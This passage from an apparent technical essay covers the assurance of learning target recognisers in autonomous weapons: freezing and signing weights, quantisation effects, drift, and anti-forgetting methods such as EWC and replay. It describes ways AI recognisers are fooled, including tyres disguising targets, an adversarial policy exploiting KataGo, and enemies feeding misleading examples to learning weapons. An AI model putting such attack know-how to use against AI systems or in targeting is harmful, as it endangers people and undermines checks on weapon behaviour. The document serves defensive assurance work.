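# Whether what a learning weapon has learned can be fixed and verified after deployment

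## Weapons that learn and what a certificate covers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. A growing number of these weapons use machine learning to recognise targets, which means that their software learns from examples what a tank looks like instead of following rules written by engineers. Armed forces test and approve a weapon before they use it. Their approval rests on the software as tested, but learning software may change afterwards, either because it keeps learning in the field or because its makers retrain it and install the result. Assurance, the engineering discipline that gathers evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, deals with whether anyone can prevent such a change or, failing that, detect and judge it.

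Drones in Ukraine already use image recognition. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reported on a Ukrainian company that equips first-person-view drones with an AI recognition system. Learning during operations seems less advanced. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, wrote that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones, which does not mean that anyone has fielded it.

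### Weights, representations and training

A vehicle recogniser can illustrate most of what can go wrong. It receives a camera image and must tell tanks from trucks and civilian buses. The recogniser is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum on. The first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last outputs a score for each kind of vehicle.

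Some made-up numbers help. Suppose the unit that produces the "tank" score receives three numbers, which happen to track how strongly the image contains a long thin tube, caterpillar tracks and a row of windows. Its weights are 2, 1.5 and −3, and the weapon treats anything scoring above 2 as a tank. A photograph of a tank produces 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so the score is 1.8 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 2.55. A bus produces 0.1, 0 and 0.9, and scores −2.5. (A real network can have many thousands of weights, and nobody assigns its units a meaning in advance.)

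The weights, 2, 1.5 and −3, are the same for every image, but the pattern 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 changes from one image to the next. The pattern is a very small internal representation, meaning the activity that an input produces inside the network and that later layers use to compute the output.

Training is the procedure that sets the weights. In the most common form, as EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes it in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, people supply examples with the right answer attached, a formula measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The usual adjustment is

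$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$, the loss, measures the error, the derivative gives how fast the error would grow if the weight $w$ grew a little, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If an early version of the recogniser gives a high tank score to a bus parked behind a flagpole, this step lowers the weight on tubes and makes the weight on windows more negative. After a great many such steps the network gets most of the examples right. Nobody has chosen the final numbers, and nothing in the procedure guarantees good answers on images unlike the examples. Corvinak, a Hungarian site, puts the condition plainly in an article on autonomous weapons: for predictions to be accurate, new data must have characteristics similar to those of the training data.

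Learning is offline if the weights stop being adjusted before the system goes into use, and online if the adjustment continues during use. A network whose weights cannot change during operation is a frozen model. Offline and online learning can use identical arithmetic, but they differ in supervision. In a laboratory, people label the images and test the result. A weapon in the field has to take its right answers from another source, perhaps an operator's confirmation or its own earlier outputs, and any wrong answer from that source is trained into the weights in the same way.

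### What a certificate asserts

States approve weapons through safety certification, through operational testing and through legal review (an assessment of whether a new or modified weapon can be used lawfully). The paperwork differs, but whoever signs asserts something of the same shape: that one fixed function, used in stated conditions, behaves acceptably. Write the recogniser as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is an image and $w$ stands for all the weights together. The assertion is then roughly

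$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\, f(x; w^*) \text{ is unacceptable} \,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, when the weights are fixed at the tested values $w^*$ and the images come from the stated conditions $D$, the chance of an unacceptable output is at most a tolerated level $\varepsilon$. This level can differ between types of error, since mistaking a bus for a tank is far worse than missing a tank.

Civil aviation regulators do not govern weapons, but they have carefully spelled out the parts of this assertion. The conditions $D$ correspond to what EASA calls the operational design domain, a formal description of the machine-learning component's operating conditions that guides both the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in use. There is an equally formal counterpart to $w^*$. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes how engineers turn the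 trained network into a fixed description before they build it into an aircraft. That description specifies a function, with no learning rate or loss function, and the engineers must make the aircraft's computer calculate that function and no other.

Approval is tied tightly to one set of weights because most of the evidence for a network comes from how that particular network performed. With ordinary software, a designer can trace each part back to a requirement and explain why it is there, so a small change needs only a small justification. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that learning breaks this link, because nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights to higher-level requirements. Evidence for one network therefore does not automatically apply to another with different weights, however similar the two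 may look.

EASA's 2024 guidance accordingly covers offline learning with the model "frozen" at the time of approval, and leaves out online learning. Even for frozen models, EASA initially accepts no machine learning in the items with the most demanding assurance levels. EASA (2026) announced a further draft, open for comment until August, that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and advanced automation in which no human user need be present. The announcement does not mention online learning. Reinforcement learning need not happen online, since a system can do all its trial and error in a simulator and then go into service frozen.

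### Four ways the assertion stops being true

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough recount a scenario from a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and technical experts on the law of future warfare. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, which is very cheap to do, and friendly sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives.

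In the toy example, the tyres break up the outline of the gun and cover part of the tracks. This shifts the internal representation from 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.1. The score falls from 2.55 to 1.25, well under the threshold, and the system misses the tank. The weights have not changed since approval. The error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those used in training or testing. Mistaking a bus for a tank would be worse. A bus with boarded-up windows and a long pipe on its roof, standing in rubble that looks a little like tracks, might produce 0.9, 0.4 and 0, and score 2.4.

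The scenario has a real counterpart. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that Russia had laid tyres over bombers at its Engels-2 air base. According to the article, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse these seekers and said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. The case shows that a military at war thought the method worth the effort, but not that tyres would work on tanks. Moore gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

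The natural response is to collect pictures of tanks with tyres, label them and train again. The retrained version then replaces the approved one. Suppose retraining raises the weight on tracks from 1.5 to 3.2. The disguised tank now scores 2.1, and the problem looks solved. But a truck whose shadowed underside gives it 0.2 for tubes, 0.6 for tracks and 0.1 for windows now scores 2.02, up from 1.0, although nobody was trying to change how trucks are scored. Testers may not think to recheck the images that would reveal this error, especially if they are in a hurry. Because weapons of one type share their software, as Corvinak points out, the update spreads the error to all of them.

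There will be pressure to update learning weapons quickly. McKee and Colclough want updates in the field "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". Moore similarly reasoned that if a new model takes six months, the adversary can defeat it the next day by putting something other than tyres on the wings. The material for frequent retraining is also becoming easier to get. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported that Ukraine is giving British companies access to battlefield data for developing drone AI. But assurance slows updates. The FAA requires fresh assurance for each new version of a system that learned offline, and accepts that this limits how often a developer can update. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the same friction as a mismatch between machine learning, where developers repeatedly revise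 data and retrain, and aviation standards built on documents and successive gates. A weapon that has changed may also need a new legal review, which takes more time.

Letting the weapon learn in the field would avoid the wait, but its weights would then change during use. The fixed $w^*$ becomes $w_t$, which depends on everything that has happened to that weapon up to time $t$. A retrained version has definite weights that can be tested, whereas a weapon that learns online may differ from the tested version within hours. A hundred weapons that leave the factory identical become a hundred different recognisers as they meet different roads, weather and vehicles. This limits the spread of any single error, but it also means that a test of one weapon gives much weaker evidence about the other ninety-nine. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so assurance has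 to address the learning itself, which it treats as a research topic.

The remaining route is easier to overlook: *a system can adapt through memory or running statistics while its weights stay unchanged.* Some networks rescale each image using the average brightness and contrast of recent images, and keep updating those averages during operation. Others carry a summary of earlier video frames forward to the next, or consult a store of examples that grows during operation. In all these designs the output depends on a stored state $s$ as well as on the image, so the function is $f(x; w^*, s)$. After the system has spent an hour over snow, the same photograph of a truck can produce a different representation and a different label. An inspector who compared the installed weights with the approved ones would detect a field update or a retrained version, but would find nothing wrong here or in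 the case of the tyres.

A recogniser with live statistics meets the definition of a frozen model, but the FAA divides systems according to whether they are static or dynamic in the operating environment, and on a literal reading this one is dynamic. The certificate can still hold on paper if the whole history of images counts as part of the input, because the function is then fixed. In principle the same applies to online learning, since the starting weights and the learning rule together make one fixed function of the entire history. However, testers must then cover histories instead of single images. A thousand test images make a thousand tests, but there are $10^{30}$ sequences of ten images drawn from them. Treating history as input therefore helps only where designers have kept its influence small, for instance by clearing the memory often or by limiting how far the averages can drift.

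### Adaptive and rule-based weapons

In the position paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Riley Simmons-Edler, Paul Lushenko and three co-authors argue that regulators should treat weapons of this kind as a separate class. They describe conventional autonomous weapons as "typically rule-based and non-adaptive". Their example is the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, which seeks out radars and behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. They say weapons built on modern AI differ in three ways: their decision processes are hard to interpret (opacity), their behaviour shifts in response to new inputs (adaptivity), and their performance degrades over time after deployment (drift). They propose extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria. It must need machine learning to function, with the risks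 that come with that, and the machine learning must contribute to targeting or the use of force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises.

The criteria do not depend on whether the weapon learns in service, which seems right because a recogniser that is fixed before deployment can also fail. In the paper's hypothetical example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The paper also describes a subtler failure, in which developers train a system on many landscapes but then repeatedly tune it for one, such as temperate Europe, and it gets worse in places it once handled.

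The paper is less helpful on causes. Its definition of "adaptivity" covers both a network whose weights are changing and a frozen one that meets an unusual image. "Drift" could come from online learning, from running statistics or from an enemy using tyres to disguise targets. These causes need different remedies. Locking the weights prevents a field update but does not help against the tyres. The paper lists 26 military systems with their developers, uses and status, but does not record which, if any, learn in service. The contrast with older weapons is also less sharp than it looks. The seekers that Russia apparently hoped to confuse match what they detect against a library loaded beforehand, which a weapon can do without learning anything in flight. The better argument for separate treatment is that an engineer can read a simple rule and work out where it will fail, but cannot do so from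 a list of weights.

For the vehicle recogniser, the first question is whether it can keep what it learned before approval, so that an update for disguised tanks doesn't change how it treats trucks and buses. The second is whether anyone can confirm this in the hours available without relying on the developer's word. These questions need separate answers. A training method might preserve the old knowledge perfectly without producing any evidence that it had done so. A good test might show that the recogniser now gets buses wrong but offer no way to correct it.

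## Freezing the weights before use

The simplest way to protect what the recogniser has learned about trucks and buses is to stop it from learning more. The developer ends training, testers examine the result, and the weapon carries exactly those weights until somebody deliberately replaces them. Someone then has to confirm, perhaps years later in a depot, that the weapon still carries the weights that were tested.

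### Hashes and signatures

Engineers confirm this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always outputs 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and the function is meant to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. In the toy recogniser, raising the weight on tracks from 1.5 to either 3.2 or 1.5001 would change the hash, but the hash doesn't show that the first change matters far more.

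The developer signs the hash with a secret key, because whoever swaps the weights could also swap an unsigned hash. The weapon holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. In the format of OpenSSF, a software security foundation, the developer lists every file in the bundle with its hash and signs the whole list once. At start-up the weapon checks the signature, hashes each file again, compares the results with the list and does not run if anything differs. Updates go through the same check before installation. A version counter can stop someone from reinstalling an old version with a valid signature and a known fault.

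NVIDIA signs its own models in this format, so that weights and configuration files pass or fail verification together. This is sensible because, if a configuration file holds the recogniser's threshold, lowering it from 2 to 0.9 would make the recogniser label a truck that scores 1.0 as a tank, even with the weights unchanged.

A match proves that the files are identical to the ones the keyholder signed, provided that the algorithms are unbroken, the key has not leaked and nobody has tampered with the checking code. It does not prove that the weights are any good, since a network trained on corrupted data still gets a valid signature. Google (2025), which calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights", recommends signing to verify integrity and provenance.

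The check also doesn't detect changes after start-up. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), a paper on embedded hardware, warns that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in a network and degrade it silently. Hashing the weights again during operation would reveal such a fault sooner, and error-correcting memory repairs many single flips, but neither helps if the fault is in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

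### The same weights on different chips

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, but field hardware often uses 8-bit integers to save memory and power. The conversion, called quantisation, moves each weight to the nearest of about 256 permitted values.

Suppose the permitted values for the toy recogniser run from −3 to 3 in steps of 3/127, or about 0.024. The weight of 2 becomes 2.008. The weight of 1.5 lies exactly halfway between two permitted values, 1.488 and 1.512. A truck whose internal representation is 0.72, 0.57, 0.1 originally scores 1.995, just under the threshold. If the converter rounds 1.5 down, the truck scores 1.994 and is still classified as a truck, but if it rounds up, the truck scores 2.007 and is misclassified as a tank.

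Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured how often conversion changes a network's decisions by converting public models with four standard tools and comparing every decision with the original's. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changed 4.07% of its decisions on 7,854 images, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 of the original's errors while introducing 114 new ones. An accuracy test would miss almost all of these changes. The changed decisions were mostly close calls, so Rane also tried a quick check that runs the 200 closest calls from a separate pool of images through both versions. It caught every converted image model that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions.

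A converted file has its own hash, so an inspector can at least see that it is new. Sharif has drafted a specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, under which developers would sign full-precision and quantised weights and tie the signing keys to specific deployed copies. An inspector could then confirm which version is installed, but testers would still need to have tested the 8-bit version.

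Verification is harder when the same file runs on different chips, because a hash of the file will match even if the outputs differ. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran an identical 8-bit file on several processors. Outputs matched on all 1,000 test images between chips that used the same low-level integer routine, but on only 958 to 965 between chips with different routines. These differences again did not affect accuracy. Integer sums are exact, but a chip must then rescale and round them, and implementations do this differently. On one Qualcomm chip, the software ignored the scaling factors in the file, and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without any error message.

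Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their 8-bit networks gave byte-identical outputs across the ARM processors of several Raspberry Pi computers. Their 32-bit outputs differed on every image when they switched the software routine, although no label changed. They attribute the differences found elsewhere to an instruction on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, that clips intermediate sums. That can't explain every case, because Shin found 35 disagreements in 1,000 between two ARM processors of designs that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also tested. The networks and software builds were different, and probably nobody should rely on a general rule in either direction. It is safer to test the signed file on the exact chip and software that the weapon will use, and to treat a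 new chip supplier as a change to the weapon.

### Adaptation without a weight change

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal number $h$ before passing it on:

$$h' = \gamma \, \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are ordinary weights, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$ over many images. In a strictly frozen network, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from training and are stored in the signed file, but some designs recompute them during use. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes methods that replace the stored values with those of the current batch of images, and one that keeps a moving average over earlier inputs.

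Suppose such a layer rescales the recogniser's signal for tracks, which had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in training. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the layer converts a tank's signal of 0.7 to 2. The weapon then films a long column of tracked vehicles, which raises the running mean to 0.6. If the standard deviation stays the same, the layer now converts a signal of 0.7 to only 0.4. The network therefore gives tracks less importance, even though every weight still matches its hash.

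Designers have a good reason to allow the statistics to be recomputed while the weights stay frozen. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. Recomputing the statistics alone raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average, and from 56.5% to 79.6% at the greatest strength. A method that also adjusted some of the weights gained 13.29 points. Most of the benefit was therefore available without changing anything that a hash of the weights would cover.

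Each method did worse than the unadapted network in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of damage and strength, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original network already handled well. A weapon could also face less varied images than a benchmark provides, since a drone following a supply road might see only trucks for an hour. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that networks using batch normalisation, the type described here, adapted less stably than those using other kinds. Some networks that adjusted weights during use ended up giving every image the same label. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse over 256 consecutive batches, so the danger seems to depend heavily on the method and on the images the system receives.

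An assessor can insist that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, and accept worse performance on degraded images. If the designers keep the adaptation, the weapon should at least record its running statistics with each decision. Otherwise, investigators who replay a photograph after a mistaken attack may get a different result from the same weights. Memory of earlier video frames raises the same problem, because a signature can cover the memory's initial contents but not what accumulates later.

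### Updates between flights and from the battlefield

The best-documented military example of rapid updating is the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developers uploaded AI software to the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew it over several days. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights that month and reports that engineers switched between different teams' programs in minutes. Developers had trained the AI agents in simulation. One team, whose agents fought simulated enemies beyond visual range, could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

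AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The figure counts lines of code, so it doesn't measure how often the teams retrained a network.

It also isn't clear whether any agent learned in the air. The U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* describes a tool for developing and testing capabilities "in real-time using machine learning". That could equally mean weights changing in flight or quick revisions between flights, which is what AFRL describes. If the second reading is right, each agent flew with frozen weights and learned on the ground.

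An AFRL official credited the speed of these updates to the aircraft's safety trip system, a safeguard outside the AI agents. The system lets engineers fly a new agent without first showing that it always flies well. Updates to a weapon that recognises targets should not be expected to be as fast, because a safeguard that detects when an aircraft is nearing its limits will not detect that a bus has been labelled as a tank, and an expendable drone has no crew to take over.

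Most public reporting on weapons in combat is about the supply of training data. The British firms with access to Ukrainian data get it through the Avengers AI Labs programme, according to Livingstone. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. In Russia, more than 40 organisations have joined a defence ministry platform that gives developers combat data, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, so the number deserves some caution. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, that the advantage will go to the system with more data and a better understanding of it. Both armies evidently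 see a reason to keep retraining their systems.

Much less is public about how a retrained network then reaches a drone, how much testing happens first, and whether the drone checks a signature. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, advises weapons developers to use version control and change logs that show a state precisely what changed between releases. For a neural network, such a log can list the new training data and the new hash, but a list of altered weights would not explain how behaviour had changed. There is no public evidence that any fielded weapon learns during a mission by adjusting its own weights in flight, and none that rules it out. Public reporting on this is little more specific than Thomas's remark about growing military interest.

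### How frozen networks age

A frozen network does not change, but the conditions it operates in can become different from those in its training data. Published measurements of this effect for military recognisers are hard to find. The nearest substitutes come from satellites and civilian drones.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, used satellite images of sites such as airports and hospitals, taken over many years. Their baseline network averaged 31.9% accuracy on images from its own training year and 25.7% on later years. Because later images may simply be harder, they also compared each old network with a fresh one:

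$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

where $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy in year $\tau$ of a network trained on year $t$. On average the baseline stayed above 60% of the fresh network's accuracy for 4.5 years. That is a very forgiving limit, and few armies would presumably accept a weapon that had lost two-fifths of the attainable accuracy. The correction for difficulty does matter, though. On a collection of American school portraits, accuracy around 1970 was about 99% in the training period and 77% afterwards, but the old network still achieved about 90% of what fresh ones could. Retraining would not have recovered the whole loss.

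A network's age can also be a poor guide to whether it still works. In *Reliable Detection of Minute Targets in High-Resolution Aerial Imagery across Temporal Shifts*, Gholizadeh, Rezapour and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find rice seedlings in drone images from 7 August 2018. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of seedlings found, was 0.783 on images from the same day, 0.904 a week later and 0.790 on 12 August 2019. On 20 August 2019 it fell to 0.480, because algae and standing water had changed the look of the fields. A rule that networks expire after a year would have coincidentally retired this one at about the right time.

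Where conditions stay similar, the loss in performance can be small. *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (2025) reports a drop of 0.9 points when a model trained on 2023 images outlined farm fields in early 2024. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), classifiers for cropland in Maine did nearly as well on other years between 2018 and 2023 as on the year they were trained on, though the paper limits this result to one region. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a released crop-mapping model at 37 sites with its weights frozen. Average accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, where its training labels came from, and 0.40 in Europe. Much of the decline came from images taken at the wrong point in the local growing season. The model still reported high confidence on those images, so an operator who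 relied on its confidence would have had little warning.

A network that scores well at approval may still degrade quickly. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many network designs on school portraits and on text. The designs that were most accurate on data from their training period degraded fastest, while frozen networks that had learned from broader collections started out less accurate but degraded more slowly. The details that best separate today's examples are often the first to change. A buyer who picks the network with the highest acceptance-test score may therefore be picking the one that will degrade fastest.

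### A fixed weakness

The main argument against freezing is that an enemy, unlike a crop, will try to fool the camera, as the tyres on Russian bombers suggest. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an opponent solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though it loses to human amateurs. It won by exploiting one blunder that KataGo would repeat indefinitely. The attackers never saw the weights and only needed to run the network on positions of their choice. An enemy who captured a working weapon might be able to do the equivalent, and a signature would not stop them because it prevents them from tampering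 with the weapon but not from studying it.

Frequent updates help less than one might hope. KataGo's developers retrained it on positions from the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new opponent then beat it in 91% of games with a different trick, which worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. Detectors of malicious internet domains face opponents who keep changing their methods, and *DRIFT* (2026) found that recently trained detectors started with low error rates but degraded rapidly within a year or two. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detection models over four periods and found that the best retrained version finished with an F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the model that was not retrained.

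If the weights are frozen, each test adds to the evidence about the same network, and engineers can reproduce a fault found in one weapon and look for it in all the others. A weapon that learned continuously would lose these advantages and would not clearly be harder to fool, since an enemy could also feed it misleading examples. Freezing the weights for each mission and replacing them between missions therefore seems the better choice, provided that the running statistics and the hardware are fixed too. Replacing the weights limits how long an enemy can exploit any one weakness. But each new set has a new hash and no test record of its own, and how much of the old evidence still applies depends on how far retraining has changed answers that nobody meant to change.

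## Anchoring a network that keeps learning

A network uses the same weights for every answer, so retraining can have side effects. When engineers raised the toy recogniser's weight on tracks, the training step used only the error on disguised tanks, so the rising scores of trucks did not affect it. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case. When a network moves from task A to task B, training adjusts the weights that A depends on so that they suit B. This causes forgetting, an often abrupt loss of performance on the old task. Training on examples of A and B together avoids it, because the errors on both tasks then affect the weights.

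A better update would have left the weight on tracks alone and raised the weight on tubes from 2 to 4, giving the disguised tank a score of 2.05 and the truck only 1.4. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect such solutions to be common, because a large network can perform equally well with many different weights, and a setting that suits the new task probably lies near the old one. Anchoring steers training towards such a solution by penalising or forbidding changes to weights, outputs or representations that earlier knowledge depends on.

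### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which anchors the weights. When training on the old task ends, EWC stores two numbers for each weight $\theta_i$: its value $a_i$ and an estimate $F_i$ of its importance to that task. Training on the new task then minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

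where $L_B$ is the new task's loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each penalty acts like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and the importance sets the spring's stiffness.

Take a network with only two weights. Their old values are (1, 0) and their importances are 10 and 0.1. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - b_i)^2$ with its optimum at $b = (0, 2)$, and $\lambda$ is 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

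$$\theta_i = \frac{b_i + \lambda F_i a_i}{1 + \lambda F_i}$$

which is an average of the new optimum and the old value, weighted by importance. The first weight ends at 10/11, or about 0.91, and the second at 2/1.1, or about 1.82. The important weight barely moves, while the other goes nearly all the way to its new optimum. The new task's loss falls from 2.5 to 0.43.

If both springs had a stiffness of 10, the weights would end at (0.91, 0.18) and the new task's loss would fall only to 2.07. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a network on handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. A uniform penalty protected the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly, while EWC let it learn both.

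EWC can itself hold weights too firmly. At $\lambda = 100$, the unimportant weight in the example also stops at 0.18. The penalties of successive tasks add up too, so at $\lambda = 1$, a hundred old tasks that each gave this weight an importance of 0.1 and left it at 0 would hold it just as firmly. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off, in which protecting old knowledge tends to reduce plasticity, the network's capacity to learn something new.

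The quadratic form comes from Bayes' rule. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the old and new data, then

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the new task's loss, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term therefore contains everything the old data can contribute, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, whose logarithm is a quadratic penalty. The width of the curve for each weight comes from the Fisher information,

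$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

which measures how strongly the probability of an output $y$ responds to a small change in the weight. It is cheap to calculate, but it treats each weight separately and describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the old values.

The vehicle recogniser shows how this can mislead. A score responds to a weight in proportion to the signal the weight multiplies, and the weight's importance is proportional to the square of that signal. An ordinary bus produces 0.1 for tubes, 0 for tracks and 0.9 for windows, so the three weights have importances in the ratio 0.01 to 0 to 0.81. If importance were measured only on such buses, EWC would let training change the weight on tracks without limit. That would change the score of the bus standing in rubble, which produces 0.4 for tracks.

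Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that their own estimates were similarly overconfident. They trained a network on one Atari video game and then added noise only in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. The noise should have had no effect, but it did as much damage as noise shaped like the changes that EWC permits. An importance estimate is therefore weak evidence that a change is safe.

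The method still helps a great deal. On sequences of ten Atari games, a network with ordinary training never learned to play more than one, while a network with EWC learned several, although it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The agent also had short-term replay and a few game-specific parameters, so the improvement was not due to EWC alone. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, but slightly poorer learning of new tasks.

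Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the weights that were important for earlier tasks near their old values and lets the others change almost freely, but it does not include a test of what the updated network outputs for a particular object, such as a bus.

### Replay of stored examples

With replay, engineers keep a sample of old labelled images, including buses, and mix them into the training on new ones. Training then measures the error on the stored images and keeps it low, but leaves every weight and internal representation free to change. If learning about disguised tanks changes the activity that a bus produces in an early layer, replay lets the later layers adjust to it, according to *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls this "active maintenance", in contrast to methods that protect old knowledge by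 preventing change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored data grows with each one. Storage seems a minor obstacle for a laboratory retraining a vehicle recogniser, since a few hundred photographs of each vehicle take up little space. It matters more for a weapon that learns in the field, which would have to carry the data and keep training on it. Li and Hoiem (2016) also point out in *Learning without Forgetting* that old data may be unrecorded or proprietary. A ministry that buys a finished recogniser may never receive the images used to train it.

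Replay protects only what the stored examples represent. If every stored image of a bus shows it on a clean road in daylight, further training can still change how the network labels a bus in rubble at dusk.

### Distillation of old outputs

Li and Hoiem designed their method for cases where the old images are gone. Before training starts, they run the new task's images through the old network and record its outputs for the old classes. They then add output units for the new classes and train these alone for a while. Finally they train the whole network to label the new images correctly while still reproducing the recorded outputs. The loss is

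$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o \sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the old network's probability for class $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the current network's, which undergoes the same transformation, and $T$ is 2. The transformation gives small probabilities more influence. If the old network gave 0.9 to "truck" and 0.1 to "bus", the targets become 0.75 and 0.25, so the new network also has to preserve the old one's slight tendency towards "bus". The general name for training one network to copy another's outputs is distillation.

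Distillation holds a network's outputs fixed while leaving its weights and representations free to change. Li and Hoiem found that it worked better than a uniform penalty on the weights, and they suspect this is because many small weight changes can add up to a large change in output. But it holds the outputs fixed only on the new images, which may look nothing like the old ones. With distillation, a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object lost 0.8 percentage points of its old accuracy after learning a set of similar objects, but 7.3 after learning handwritten digits. In another test, a network trained to recognise scenes lost 3.8 points after learning bird species. It lost 8.4 with no protection and 1.5 when it trained on old and new images together.

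Photographs of tanks covered in tyres contain few buses, so reproducing the old outputs on them does little to preserve the recogniser's ability to identify buses. The old network's output for a disguised tank is also the mistake that the engineers want to correct, so they would have to leave the "tank" output out of the distillation, or treat "disguised tank" as a new class with its own output.

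Li and Hoiem also tried the method on a tracker that learns online, retraining itself as it follows an object through a video. The tracker's score rose from 0.373 to 0.383, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A penalty on moving representations

Engineers can also anchor the representation itself. They record the activity that a set of old images produces in some layer, and penalise training for moving it. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, added such a penalty to replay:

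$$L = L_{\text{replay}} + \lambda_a \left\langle \frac{\lVert r_\theta(x) - r_1(x) \rVert^2}{N} \right\rangle$$

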